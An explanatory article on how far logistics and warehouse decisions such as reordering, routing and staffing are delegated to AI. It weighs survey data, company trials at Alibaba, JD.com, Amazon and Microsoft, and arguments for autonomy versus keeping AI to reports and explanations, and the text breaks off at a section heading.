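# How far to delegate logistics and warehouse decisions to AI, and where human oversight should remain

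## Operational decisions and the degrees to which they can be delegated

Much of logistics consists of small decisions that recur every day or every few minutes, such as how many units to reorder, which shelf to put them on, which road a van should take, and which workers should pick and which should pack. These are operational decisions, unlike strategic ones such as where to build a warehouse. Companies handed many operational decisions to software long ago. They are now trying out AI agents for the same work. These are systems, usually built on the language models behind chatbots, that assess a situation and take actions through other software. Researchers, consultants, vendors and managers disagree about how far such software should act alone and where a person should still check it.

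### One order through the warehouse

Suppose a customer buys an electric kettle from an online shop. Weeks earlier, the retailer decided how many kettles to buy from the manufacturer and when (replenishment). When the pallet arrived, the warehouse chose where to store it (slotting), ideally near the packing tables if kettles sell fast. Once the customer's order comes in, a picker needs a route to the kettle and everything else on the list. At the packing table, somebody chooses a box and decides whether the kettle ships with the customer's other items or alone.

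All of this work depends on staffing decisions about how many people to call in for the shift and whom to move from picking to packing when parcels pile up. Truck loading comes next, and the parcels for the last stop should go in first. The delivery route sets the order of stops. If a road floods or a port closes, someone has to reroute goods already in transit.

These decisions differ considerably in how quickly they must be made and how much error they can tolerate. The entries below are approximate, and a grocer's timings will be shorter than a spare-parts dealer's.

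| Decision | How often it comes up | When the result shows | How easily a company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replenishment | Daily or weekly for each product | After the lead time (the delay between ordering and receiving), so days to months | Easily until the supplier ships; after that it must sell, return or write off any surplus |
| Storage place | At each delivery, with occasional reshuffles | Over days or weeks, in the distance pickers walk | With some labour: someone has to move the goods |
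| Picking route | Every few minutes for each picker | Within minutes | Trivially; the next route starts afresh |
| Packing | At every order | At once if the box is too small, days later if the item breaks in transit | Easily until the parcel leaves |
| Staffing | Shift plans days or weeks ahead, task changes during the shift | Within hours | Moving a worker back takes minutes; nobody can give back a cancelled shift afterwards |
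| Truck loading | At every departure | At the first stops | At the dock, for the price of a delay; hardly at all on the road |
| Delivery route | Daily for each vehicle, with changes on the way | By the evening | The driver can reorder the stops that remain |
| Rerouting after a disruption | Irregularly | Hours for a van, weeks for a container | Often not at all once the goods are on another ship |

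Most decisions that come up every few minutes have quick results and are cheap to reverse. Replenishment is an exception, because with daily ordering and a four-week lead time, a bad rule can place about twenty more orders before the first one arrives. A retailer's orders are its supplier's demand, so swings in orders can grow from one stage of the supply chain to the next (the bullwhip effect).

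### Three kinds of decision software

The oldest kind consists of ordering formulas and route optimisers. An ordering formula is a fixed mathematical rule from operations research that turns stock, demand and lead time into an order quantity. A common version works with a target, the base-stock level. Each period the software adds the stock on the shelf to the stock on its way, compares the sum with the target and orders the difference. The target has to cover expected demand until the order arrives and through the period of its arrival, plus a cushion for uncertainty:

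target = μ(L + 1) + z · σ · √(L + 1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand per period, L is the lead time in periods, and z sets the size of the cushion. The formula treats demand as roughly bell-shaped and independent from one period to the next. To choose z, the company weighs running out against overstocking. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) express this trade-off in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* as the critical fractile, p/(p + h), where p is the profit on a unit sold and h is the cost of holding a unit for one period.

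In an invented example, a kettle earns 4 dollars and costs 1 dollar a day to hold. The fractile is then 0.8, meaning the target should suffice in 80% of cases, and z is about 0.84. With average sales of 10 a day, a standard deviation of 3 and a lead time of 4 days, the target is about 56 kettles. If 20 are on the shelf and 25 are on their way, the software orders 11. Anyone can check the calculation, and the same inputs always produce the same order. Route optimisers apply similar mathematics to vans and pickers, searching for a short or cheap sequence of stops that respects constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery windows.

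Baek and colleagues point out that such formulas typically assume steady demand and known lead times, and can perform poorly when either changes.

Trained models learn from past data or from simulated trial and error. A prediction model might forecast tomorrow's orders, which a formula or a person then turns into a staffing plan. A control model outputs the action itself, such as the quantity to order. *Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*, an article in the trade magazine MHL News, reports that the research and advisory firm Gartner groups demand forecasting, labour planning and route optimisation together as "traditional AI", and considers slotting and labour forecasting proven warehouse uses. Gartner also describes the whole group as transparent and repeatable. That description fits a base-stock formula better than a large neural network, whose answers may be repeatable but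 not easy to explain.

AI agents built on language models can use information that a formula has no input for, such as a product description, the date of a holiday or an email about a strike. In tests by Baek and colleagues, language models used knowledge such as the seasonality of swimwear and detected when shipments had gone missing. They also had difficulty tracking goods in transit and sometimes mistook random noise for a real change in demand. The best results came when the formula recommended an order and the language model could change it. On 1,320 simulated cases, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model, this combination scored 0.538 on a normalised measure of profit, against 0.494 for the language model alone and 0.445 for the formula alone. An "AI agent" in a warehouse may therefore include a decades-old formula, and a company can delegate decisions to the formula and the language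 model to different degrees.

Formulas and optimisers have long run without anyone approving each decision. Managers don't approve every picker's route through the warehouse, for example. The *Transportation Pulse Report 2026*, from the freight-software vendor Transporeon, says that supply-chain decisions have used rule-based logic and deterministic optimisation for decades. Practice in ordering is more mixed. Many retailers send routine orders automatically and have planners review only exceptions, whereas Baek and colleagues describe a norm in which the formula recommends and a human expert decides. Few people in the industry dispute that software may make some decisions alone, but they disagree about which other decisions to delegate, to which kind of software, and with what remaining checks.

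### Six degrees of delegation

Several arrangements lie between a screen that displays stock levels and a system that runs by itself, and calling all of them "automation" causes much confusion. Six degrees of delegation cover most of what companies do.

1. Report. The software shows that the kettles on the shelf will last four more days. A planner works out what to do about it.
2. Recommend. The software proposes a decision, and a person has to carry it out. An example is the simulator that MIT CTL (2026), the Center for Transportation & Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed with the warehouse-systems vendor Mecalux: it recommends stock levels and transport strategies across several warehouses.
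3. Act after approval. The software drafts a purchase order for 300 kettles and sends it once a buyer has clicked "approve".
4. Act unless vetoed. At four o'clock the software posts the next morning's assignment of workers to picking and packing. It takes effect unless the shift manager changes it by six.
5. Act within limits. An agent reorders tape and cardboard by itself up to 2,000 dollars a day, a guardrail it cannot exceed, and passes anything larger to a person.
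6. Act with no routine check. The warehouse system sends each picker the next route, and nobody looks at it before or afterwards unless something goes wrong.

Each decision has its own degree of delegation, and one warehouse can easily use all six degrees in the same afternoon. "How automated is this company?" is therefore a poor question, though surveys often ask it.

Scales of this sort go back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 set out ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts without any human involvement. In the middle, a level at which the computer acts only if a human approves is followed by one at which it acts unless a human vetoes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension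 by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and argued that designers should decide how far to automate each one. A warehouse might fully automate stock counts and demand forecasts but still have a buyer choose every order.

Critics of the ten levels object to arranging them on a single line. According to a critique hosted by STS Roundtable, such a line represents only situations in which more automation necessarily means less human control, and Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The objection also applies to the six degrees. A manager who sets a tight spending cap gives up control of individual orders but may control total spending more firmly than one who approves two hundred orders a day without reading them.

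Industry scales tend to be coarser. Boute (2021) presented four steps for a supply-chain "control tower", a central system for monitoring and directing the flow of goods: visibility, alerts, decision support and autonomous operation. In the third step, users make decisions based on agents' recommendations, and in the fourth, the agents run the network without human intervention. Approval, veto and fixed limits fall between these two steps, and most of the current debate is about them.

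In 2021, Boute and his colleague Jan Van Mieghem also distinguished between human control and human oversight, a distinction that cuts across these scales. With human control, a person makes each decision, perhaps with advice from the software. With human oversight, the software makes the decisions while a person watches, steers and can step in. Baek and colleagues compared the two in an inventory game with 69 participants. In the control version, participants read the AI's recommendation and its reasoning, then entered the final order. In the oversight version, the AI placed the orders and paused every four periods so that participants could offer guidance.

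People keep control of a decision when the software only reports, recommends, or acts after approval. When it acts within limits, people have oversight rather than control, and when it acts with no routine check, only minimal oversight remains. A veto is harder to classify. A shift manager who can veto tomorrow's assignments formally controls them, but if the list arrives during the evening rush and nobody opens it, the software's assignments take effect without human review.

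### How far companies have gone

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of companies that use AI agents or autonomous decision-making ranged from 1% to 56%, depending on who ran the survey, who responded and what they were asked. Most of the figures come from companies that sell the software or advise on buying it.

The highest adoption figure is for warehouses. In an MIT CTL and Mecalux survey of nearly 2,000 supply-chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries, 56% reported agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration, according to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports that only 22% of the 1,000 senior executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini in 13 countries had piloted or implemented AI agents in their supply chains, up from 16% in 2025. Capgemini's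 figure includes pilots, so the gap in actual deployment is even wider.

The samples probably explain part of the difference, since warehouse staff and senior executives see different things. Definitions matter at least as much. *AI is Embedded in 60% of Warehouses* (MHL News, 2025) reports that more than nine in ten warehouses in the previous MIT and Mecalux survey used "some form of AI or advanced automation", which can include equipment that doesn't learn. The 56% is best read as an upper bound, because some of those respondents may well be counting software that Capgemini's executives would not call an agent.

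In the MIT and Mecalux survey, AI agents act without human approval on inventory movements in 51% of the agentic use cases that respondents described, and on data corrections in 42%. The share drops to 22% for commitments to customers and 12% for financial decisions. These are shares of use cases, not of companies. The order roughly matches the table of decisions. A company can move a misplaced pallet back, while a payment or a promised delivery date involves an outside party. The most common arrangement was "human-on-the-loop", in which the AI works within set limits and employees monitor rather than control it. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, and only 36% of the agentic ones had significant gains that were quantified and documented.

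Transport lags well behind. Transporeon surveyed more than 230 shippers, carriers and logistics providers in Europe and the United States, about half of them shippers. According to *AI Today in Transportation Management* (2025) by Talking Logistics, whose host helped produce the report, 36% of shippers had basic or moderate AI in their transport management system, and about 25% used no AI. Only 1%, or about one company, reported advanced capabilities such as autonomous decision-making. Shchedrina, in *Survey*, an article for the trade site Trucknews, reported from the same data that only 13% of carriers and logistics providers supported fully autonomous decisions in such a system. MIT CTL
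 found a similar pattern in about 20 interviews with freight professionals, with Excel and email still deeply embedded and AI mostly supporting analysis.

BCG's *From Copilots to Enterprise Transformation* (2026) puts AI adoption of any kind across supply chains as a whole at about 44%, in a study of 1,250 respondents, and maturity at scale below 25%. One of BCG's showcase clients, a consumer-goods company, uses agents to recommend stock transfers and rushed orders, which human analysts then validate. People therefore still make the critical decisions in this example, even though it comes from a presentation meant to sell agents.

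In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 57% of companies expected that by 2028 AI would take or carry out more than a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions by itself. This is less ambitious than it sounds, because picking routes are so numerous that a warehouse with an ordinary route optimiser might already pass that mark on a simple count of decisions. Capgemini found that 25% of executives expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% a year earlier, and that 84% wanted people to keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions.

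Gartner's forecasts are the most widely quoted, and they concern three different things. Gartner (2025) predicted what vendors will sell, with half of cross-functional supply-chain software products using agents to execute decisions autonomously by 2030. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of enterprises that use supply-chain software will have adopted agentic features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025, although deployment will lag behind availability. That 5% is less than a third of Capgemini's figure for 2025, another sign of how loosely people use the word "agent". In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would resolve 60% of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031.

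Gartner's public announcements do not explain how it arrived at these percentages, so the percentages are better evidence of what the industry is preparing for than of what will happen. The disruption forecast is the most ambitious, since rerouting is among the hardest decisions to undo. In the same announcement, Gartner advised companies to fully automate only low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and the data is often missing.

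## The case for letting AI decide with few human overrides

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest recent case for delegation. The researchers work at Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech, and David Simchi-Levi is also a "Luminary" at Accenture, a consultancy. They say companies have spent a decade automating supply chains, but people still write the rules, coordinate between departments and make the management decisions. They argue that a group of AI agents could take over forecasting, inventory planning and ordering with minimal human oversight, and adjust as conditions change. They write that the day when AI can make all these decisions "has arrived—at least in the lab". Their evidence is a simulated four-stage supply chain in which the best agents cut costs by up to 67% compared with student teams.

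Even these proponents recommend spending caps and advise companies to start with pilots in bounded settings, but they would drop the routine approval of individual decisions. People would set goals and limits, and managers would spend their time on supplier relationships and network design.

Operations teams at Alibaba, JD.com and Amazon already let AI run parts of their business with few human overrides, and have published unusually detailed accounts of it. Their systems are mostly trained models, not language-model agents. Four arguments recur in this literature.

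### More decisions than people can review

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has ordered all the products Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its consumer shopping platform, since October 2025. It covers more than 100,000 products and about 20 main warehouses that each control their own stock, which makes over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Each combination typically comes up for review every four or seven days, so there are roughly 140,000 to 250,000 decisions a day. Checking them all at thirty seconds each would take between 150 and 260 people working full-time.

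Alibaba could afford 150 reviewers, but their checks may not be worth the expense. The company estimates that the system saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital, which is less than 90,000 yuan per reviewer. Paying people to review every order could use up most of that saving, and thirty seconds per order is too little time to find many mistakes.

Advocates add that people do this work badly because it is dull. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, a single Tmall buyer sometimes managed thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. After Alibaba handed the slow sellers to an algorithm, the number of products per buyer fell by 70%, and buyers had more time for the products that bring in most of the sales.

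There are too many orders for a person to approve each one, but a person could still approve the hundred largest each day. Many retailers already use people in this way, to review only the exceptions.

### The cost of waiting

An approval step causes delay even if the person approves everything. How much the delay matters varies a great deal, and for routine orders it matters less than advocates tend to imply. The kettles in the previous section had a lead time of four days and a target of about 56. If a buyer clears the approval queue once a day, the lead time is effectively five days and the target rises to about 66. Nearly all of the extra ten kettles cover another day's sales, and the cushion against uncertainty grows by about half a kettle.

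Waiting does far more harm when the decision comes up every few minutes, as with a picker's route, or when conditions are changing quickly. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from China's COVID-19 lockdowns. In April 2022, more than 81% of JD.com's orders in Jiangsu Province arrived late, and complaints about delayed orders in Shanghai rose by 213%. The team argues that a retailer must detect such disruptions at once and can't rely on local staff to judge when to report them. JD.com therefore built a system that estimates how many days each district needs to clear its backlog and new orders, and assigns the district one of four alert levels. At the higher levels, the system notifies everyone involved and updates the delivery dates that customers see.

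The first version of JD.com's alert system reacted too fast. When all workers had to take a COVID-19 test, the estimate jumped and the alert level changed with it, so the company's responses kept changing too. JD.com then required the estimate to stay above the threshold for two days before the system raised an alert. The team gave up some speed for stability, but used a software rule to do this rather than a human approver.

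### Decisions that depend on each other

A buyer who reviews one order at a time can easily miss its effects on everything else. Software can account for some of them. One of Alibaba's earlier algorithms learned how suppliers respond to the size of an order. Linwei Xin, who co-authored the research on it, told Chicago Booth that if a retailer orders twice the normal volume during a disruption, for example, the lead time might grow by 30% and the share of the order that the supplier delivers might fall by 20%. A buyer who doubles an order to be safe could therefore have less stock while waiting for it to arrive.

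JD.com's team also points out that the traditional method forecasts sales, estimates the supplier's lead time and then calculates an order, so errors in the early steps carry over into the order. JD.com instead adopted an "end-to-end" model, which Qi and colleagues published in 2023. A mathematical procedure calculates what the best order would have been in past periods, where demand is known, and a neural network learns to produce that order directly from data on sales, suppliers, the product and current stock. The network also forecasts sales and lead time, but it doesn't have to calculate the order from those forecasts.

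Robot routing is probably the clearest case for central optimisation, since the best path for one robot depends on where hundreds of others are going, and no supervisor could approve each turn. In 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the movements of its warehouse robots, and said it would improve their travel time by 10%. This is the company's own figure and deserves less weight than the inventory trials below.

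AI's ability to link decisions across products is a weaker argument for delegating purchasing than it sounds. Alibaba's current system decides each product's order from that product's own data, and Baek and colleagues consider it generally unnecessary to optimise the stock of different items jointly. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) propose optimising replenishment together with the product recommendations shown to customers, which could stop a shop from promoting kettles it is about to run out of. But linking decisions across products has contributed little to the success of the large deployments.

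### Bias and inconsistency in human decisions

The best evidence against human overrides comes from Alibaba, whose buyers had traditionally received recommendations from an algorithm, which they could ignore. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied a new arrangement in which the algorithm's order was final. The comparison ran on Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021, after an earlier test at the Shanghai branch of Alibaba's supermarket chain, Freshippo. The algorithms had lower stockout rates than the buyers and held less stock.

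During lockdowns, buyers panicked and placed larger orders, yet their products sold out more often. Everyone was ordering at once, so large orders took longer to arrive. The algorithm could detect the change in suppliers' behaviour and did not respond with the same larger orders. The researchers estimate that for goods with 10 million dollars in daily sales, the simpler algorithm could add 19 million dollars a year to profit (about 0.5% of annual sales), and the version that models the supplier could add 31 million (about 0.85%). Three of the four authors worked for Alibaba.

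The same study also identifies work that should stay with people. The algorithms did best on slow-moving products. Xin told Chicago Booth that suppliers sometimes share inside information that no model can capture, and that products with frequent promotions need coordination with marketing. Both are forms of private information, the usual reason for allowing overrides.

The consistency argument is also stronger for formulas and trained ordering models, which are normally repeatable, than for language-model agents, which may not be. In the simulation by Long and colleagues, the agents' costs varied between identical runs.

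### What the deployed systems achieved

There are two other published trials. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) tested a buying policy that Amazon had trained by replaying historical data, and *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model at JD.com. Company employees took part in all five studies below, so the figures are largely the companies' own. The first three studies are now dated, and the last two cover later developments.

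| Study | Company and period | Scale | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Alibaba, 2020–21 | Products on Tmall | Human buyers | Fewer stockouts, less stock |
| Hu and colleagues | JD.com, May–August 2020 | Tea utensils and condiments | Manual ordering of similar products | Fewer days of stock |
| Madeka and colleagues | Amazon, 26 weeks | 10,000 products, assigned at random | The existing ordering formula | About 12% less stock, no detectable change in revenue |
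| Xie and colleagues | Alibaba, April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the previous software | Stock sat 1 day less (imported) or 2 days less (domestic), stockouts about the same |
| Zhao and colleagues | JD.com, September 2025 | 331 snack products | The existing algorithm | Stock sat 5.27 days less, holding cost fell about 30%, in-stock rate rose 2.29% |

Amazon's trial has the most convincing design, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the new policy got the easier products. The policy cut stock by 12%, plus or minus 6, which is still considerable uncertainty. *Deep Inventory Management* also reports a replay of historical data in which the policy earned 79% of what perfect foresight would have earned, against 65% for a standard formula. A follow-up, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), adds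 two trials of a later version. Reward, a measure of profit, rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, but stock also rose, by 11.1% and 3.3%. Less stock is therefore not always a sign of a better policy, although most of these studies treat it as one.

JD.com's 2020 pilot is weaker evidence for autonomy than it first appears, because it did not remove overrides. Sales managers could change or ignore any recommendation. They accepted 14% of the order value unchanged at the start and about 71% two months later. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the managers had become convinced of the model's value. That may well be right, but the algorithm team was also in close contact with the managers throughout, which could have raised acceptance by itself.

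Alibaba's newer figures show how much the result can depend on the comparison. In July 2024, the company tried the new system on 10% of its imported products and found that the time stock sat fell by 9.53 days relative to the other 90%. However, Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, and some of those would probably have improved anyway. The broader comparison of April 2025 showed a gain of only one or two days. That is still worth having at Alibaba's size, since the company estimates that it reduces stock by 350 million yuan, out of an assumed 5 billion. Alibaba also reports that imported stock turned over 20% faster in July and August 2025 than a year earlier, but many other things could have changed in that year.

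Autonomy has also spread to the most important products. In 2021 the algorithms took the slow sellers, which buyers were glad to give up, and left the important products to buyers. In April 2025 the largest gains were on the best-selling domestic products, at about four days, compared with less than one day for the slowest.

The trials since 2022 all compare new software with old software rather than with people, presumably because the old software had already taken over much of the ordering. Supporters of autonomy can reasonably point out that the companies involved no longer treat manual ordering as the baseline. However, the trials can't show whether an attentive buyer who could overrule the new software would have improved on its decisions.

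### From ordering systems to general agents

Each of these systems does one narrow job with a goal the company can measure. Alibaba scores its model on how often a product runs out and how long stock sits. In the offline tests, one percentage point fewer stockouts was worth roughly two days of stock. Amazon could also test a new policy on years of past sales before using it for real orders, assuming that customer demand doesn't depend on what the retailer orders. An agent that negotiates with a supplier or reroutes a container has no comparable score, and the other side would respond differently depending on what the agent did. Success in replenishment is therefore weak evidence of how such an agent would perform.

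Even within replenishment, learned systems needed a good deal of help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites earlier research in which learned policies matched strong rules on some classic inventory problems only after expensive tuning, and often lost to specialised ones. Xie and colleagues got past this by building the old ordering formula into the model:

order = max(w · f − total stock, 0)

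Total stock includes goods on their way. f stands for five quantities: short- and long-term past sales, short- and long-term forecasts, and a constant. The neural network sets the weights w, and w · f is the target. This is the base-stock rule from the previous section with a learned target. The structure steers training towards sensible orders without ruling out others. When Alibaba trained the same kind of model without this structure, the stockout rate in offline tests was about 10 percentage points higher and stock sat six days longer. Columbia Business School, where one of the study's authors teaches, says the lesson is that AI works best without complete freedom. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, likewise builds known properties of good ordering rules into its networks to make them more robust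 and easier to interpret.

Defenders of autonomous agents rightly point out that an agent can call formulas and optimisers instead of doing the arithmetic itself. It might read an email about a port strike, enter a longer lead time and let the formula calculate the order. Long and colleagues found that newer models often applied the base-stock rule without being told to. The benefit depends on how the agent and the formula divide the work. In tests by Baek and colleagues, a language model that only estimated the formula's inputs scored 0.501, about the same as the language model alone and well below the 0.538 it reached when it could change the formula's recommendation.

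An optimiser does the calculation, but the agent still has to decide which tool to use, what numbers to enter and when to disregard the answer. If it misreads the email and enters a lead time of 40 days instead of 4, the formula will correctly calculate a target of about 426 kettles when 56 would be enough. The trials at Alibaba, JD.com and Amazon provide no evidence about such mistakes, because no agent chose the inputs. A cap on order size would limit the damage, which is why even Long and colleagues want guardrails around agents that otherwise decide alone.

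## The case for limiting AI to reports, forecasts and explanations

Even an agent with a spending cap can buy the wrong goods, and some practitioners would not let one place orders at all. They think AI should forecast demand, answer planners' questions and explain other software's decisions, which keeps it at the two lowest degrees of delegation, report and recommend. They would leave difficult decisions to people and routine ones to established formulas and optimisers. "AI" here mostly means language models and the agents built on them, since hardly anyone objects to a route optimiser setting picking routes.

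*AI agents shouldn't run your supply chain*, a 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, proposes that agents detect anomalies and simulate scenarios for people to act on, with more autonomy as companies get better at tracking physical goods. Its author directs data products and AI at Wiliot, a company that sells tracking data. The article argues that even an agent with access to every email and forecast in a company can lack the reason behind a number. A sudden rise in stock might be preparation for a promotion that few colleagues have heard about, and a manager might tolerate a late supplier because of a delicate negotiation. Suppliers and carriers also guard their own data, so no system covers the whole chain.

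That condition suits a seller of tracking data, but for two decades researchers have measured differences between what the database records and what is actually in the warehouse.

### Stock records that don't match the shelf

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, found errors in 65% of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer. Many of the errors were large enough to matter. Kang and Gershwin (2004) cite an earlier analysis, apparently of the same records, in which 20% were off by six or more items.

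Later counts found similar error rates. In a three-year project that ended around 2019, ECR Group, a retail-industry group, found errors in about 60% of inventory records at seven large European retailers. The share ranged from 6% at one fashion retailer, which had small stockrooms and tight security, to 73% at the worst retailer. *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies* (Glock, Syntetos and Rekik, 2025) puts the usual range at 50% to 70%, citing earlier studies. It also notes that retailers don't agree on what counts as an error. Five missing cans of beans hardly matter in a shop that sells hundreds, but ECR Group counted a record as wrong if it was off by a single unit.

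There is less evidence from warehouses, where records may be better because customers don't handle the goods. Supply Chain Management Review's *Inventory accuracy essential but often overlooked* describes an electronics retailer where 25% of the records for a new store were wrong before it opened, which suggests the errors came from the distribution centre.

A wrong record leads to a wrong order. Suppose the system shows 20 kettles that someone has stolen or misplaced. The ordering formula from the earlier example keeps 56 kettles on the shelf or on their way, but 20 of those are missing. The remaining 36 cover less than four days' sales and have to last for five, so the shelf is often empty. Some products are never reordered, because the shelf is empty while the record stays above the level that triggers an order, and without sales the record never changes. At one of ECR Group's retailers,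 8.8% of products had no stock and no sales throughout an experiment that included twelve stock counts.

Correcting stock records seems to increase sales. In ECR Group's main experiment, stores that counted their stock and fixed the errors then sold 4% to 8% more than similar stores that didn't. The true gain could well be smaller, because the researchers and retailers matched the stores rather than assigning them at random, and DeHoratius and Raman had estimated the revenue lost to such errors at just over 1%.

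Inaccurate stock records are a good reason to count stock, but a weaker reason to keep AI from placing orders. A buyer at head office reads the same database as the agent and will approve the same wrong order unless somebody checks the shelf. Staff don't always improve the records either. At one retailer, ECR Group found larger errors where employees had adjusted the records more heavily by hand, although they may have made more changes where the records were already bad. Ordering formulas have also used these records for decades. The TechRadar argument is more convincing for promotions and negotiations, which a buyer may know about even if they never appear in a database.

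AI that only reports can help find bad stock records. It could list products that normally sell every day but have sold nothing for a week, even though the system shows them in stock. If the list is wrong, an employee loses only the time it takes to check the shelf.

### Mistakes that someone can still discard

Suppose a duplicated file doubles a retailer's forecast of kettle sales from 10 a day to 20. If the forecast only appears in a report, a planner may notice the unusual number and discard it. If an AI agent has already ordered the extra kettles and the supplier has shipped them, the retailer has to keep them, sell them cheaply or pay to return them.

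This difference matters most for large, rare decisions. For routine orders, the next decision can often correct the last one. The doubled forecast would raise the target from about 56 kettles to 106, so the formula would order 50 too many. Once someone fixed the forecast, it would order nothing for about five days while the surplus sold. A later order can't correct a container sent on the wrong ship or a seasonal order that arrives after the season.

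Supporters also argue that someone has to answer for the result. ketteQ, which sells supply-chain planning software, says on its blog that leaders must be able to explain why a decision was made and what it assumed, and that "the system decided" is not a defensible answer. That is right, but it doesn't follow that a person must make each decision. A manager can answer for an ordering rule she chose and tested, just as she answers for a formula that nobody checks daily. The argument is stronger against language-model agents, whose actions are harder to predict. A later section considers whether their records and explanations would satisfy an auditor.

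### A language model that explains an optimiser's plan

The best-documented example of this limited role comes from Microsoft. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company supplies servers to its hundreds of data centres. An optimiser chooses the supplier, delivery date and exact place in the building for each group of servers. Planners then confirm that the plan makes business sense, but most are not experts in optimisation. Finding out what it would cost to deliver some servers a week earlier could take them days of back-and-forth with engineers.

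Microsoft connected a language model to the optimiser so that planners could ask it directly. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, explain the method with a small coffee company that has three suppliers, two roasteries and three cafés. One question goes through these steps:

1. The planner types: "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?"
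2. The software adds similar questions with correct answers in code, plus notes on the available functions, and sends everything to the language model.
3. The language model writes a short piece of code. Here it is a single constraint, which sets the quantity shipped from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to zero.
4. A safeguard checks the code. If the code fails, the language model can try again.
5. The optimiser solves the whole problem again with the extra constraint. With the costs published for the example, the cheapest plan goes from 2,470 dollars to 2,760, a rise of about 12%. Supplier 1 now ships to roastery 1 instead, and roastery 2 roasts less than half as much as before.
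6. The language model turns the result into a written answer and compares it with the original plan.

The language model translates the question and the answer, and the optimiser does all the calculation. The new plan is only for comparison, so the coffee keeps moving under the old plan until a person changes it.

At Microsoft, the system used GPT-4 and was right about 90% of the time. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that planners now get answers in minutes rather than days, and estimate that the system saves planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating the plan. The 23% is probably the better guide to its value, since the tool handles only the most common questions. A second tool compares successive versions of the demand plan and emails planners a list of the changes, including who made each one and why. This used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. Three of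 the four authors work for Microsoft, and the paper describes no control group.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also explain why they stopped at small changes to an existing model. When they asked language models to build a whole supply chain model from a description, the results were reliable only for simple chains, and the researchers had no good tools for checking the others. That was in 2025. Simchi-Levi has since co-written the case for autonomous agents with Long and colleagues, so he evidently doesn't see translation as the limit of AI's role.

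*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) tested a similar division of labour for small businesses without analysts. A language model collects the details a solver needs, such as costs and delivery times, by questioning the owner. The solver calculates an ordering rule, and the language model explains it. Inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o decided on orders by itself. Giving GPT-4o the correct inputs did not improve its results, which suggests that its weakness was calculation rather than missing information.

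This is good evidence for leaving the mathematics to a solver, although the "owners" were simulated by another language model, trained on real conversations, and GPT-4o is now an old model. In the newer tests by Baek and colleagues, the best arrangement also let the language model change the order recommended by the formula. A strict advice-only rule would forbid this unless a person approved the change.

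### When the report is wrong

Critics of this view reply that people act on reports, so a false report can also send out the wrong goods. Li and colleagues saw that the language model sometimes wrote code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for example because it had matched a name incorrectly. In the coffee example, a constraint on the wrong name might block nothing. The optimiser would then return the old plan at 2,470 dollars, and the planner would read that dropping the route costs nothing. If she acted on that report and dropped the route, real shipments would change and the company would pay 290 dollars more than she expected.

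The safeguard might not catch harmless code that answers the wrong question. In AG2's *OptiGuide with Nested Chats in AutoGen*, a public re-implementation of the system, the safeguard's instructions are only to check whether the code is safe to run or malicious.

Questions can be unclear too. Li and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks to deliver some servers "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. In their tests on five supply-chain problems, GPT-4 scored 93% when the prompt included examples of the same type of question, and at best 84% when it didn't. The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer failed a whole set of similar questions. Newer models would probably do better, but unfamiliar questions are often the ones a planner most needs help with.

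Defenders of the bounded role reasonably answer that a report at least gives someone the chance to catch the mistake. How useful that chance is depends on how easy the report is to check. Simchi-Levi and colleagues mention a carmaker that used a language model to read thousands of supplier contracts and found millions of dollars in unclaimed discounts for large orders. A buyer can confirm such a discount by reading the relevant clause in the contract. The coffee answer would be just as easy to check if it began with the exact route that the software had blocked. A bare statement that costs will not change gives the planner nothing to check, and people often fail to check even when they could, as a later section shows.

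Forecasts are a harder case because many companies feed them straight into an ordering formula. The doubled kettle forecast would then become an order for 50 extra kettles without anyone reading it. Limiting AI to forecasts therefore protects a company only if a person checks each forecast before it becomes an order, or software at least screens it for implausible numbers.

### Where advice comes too late

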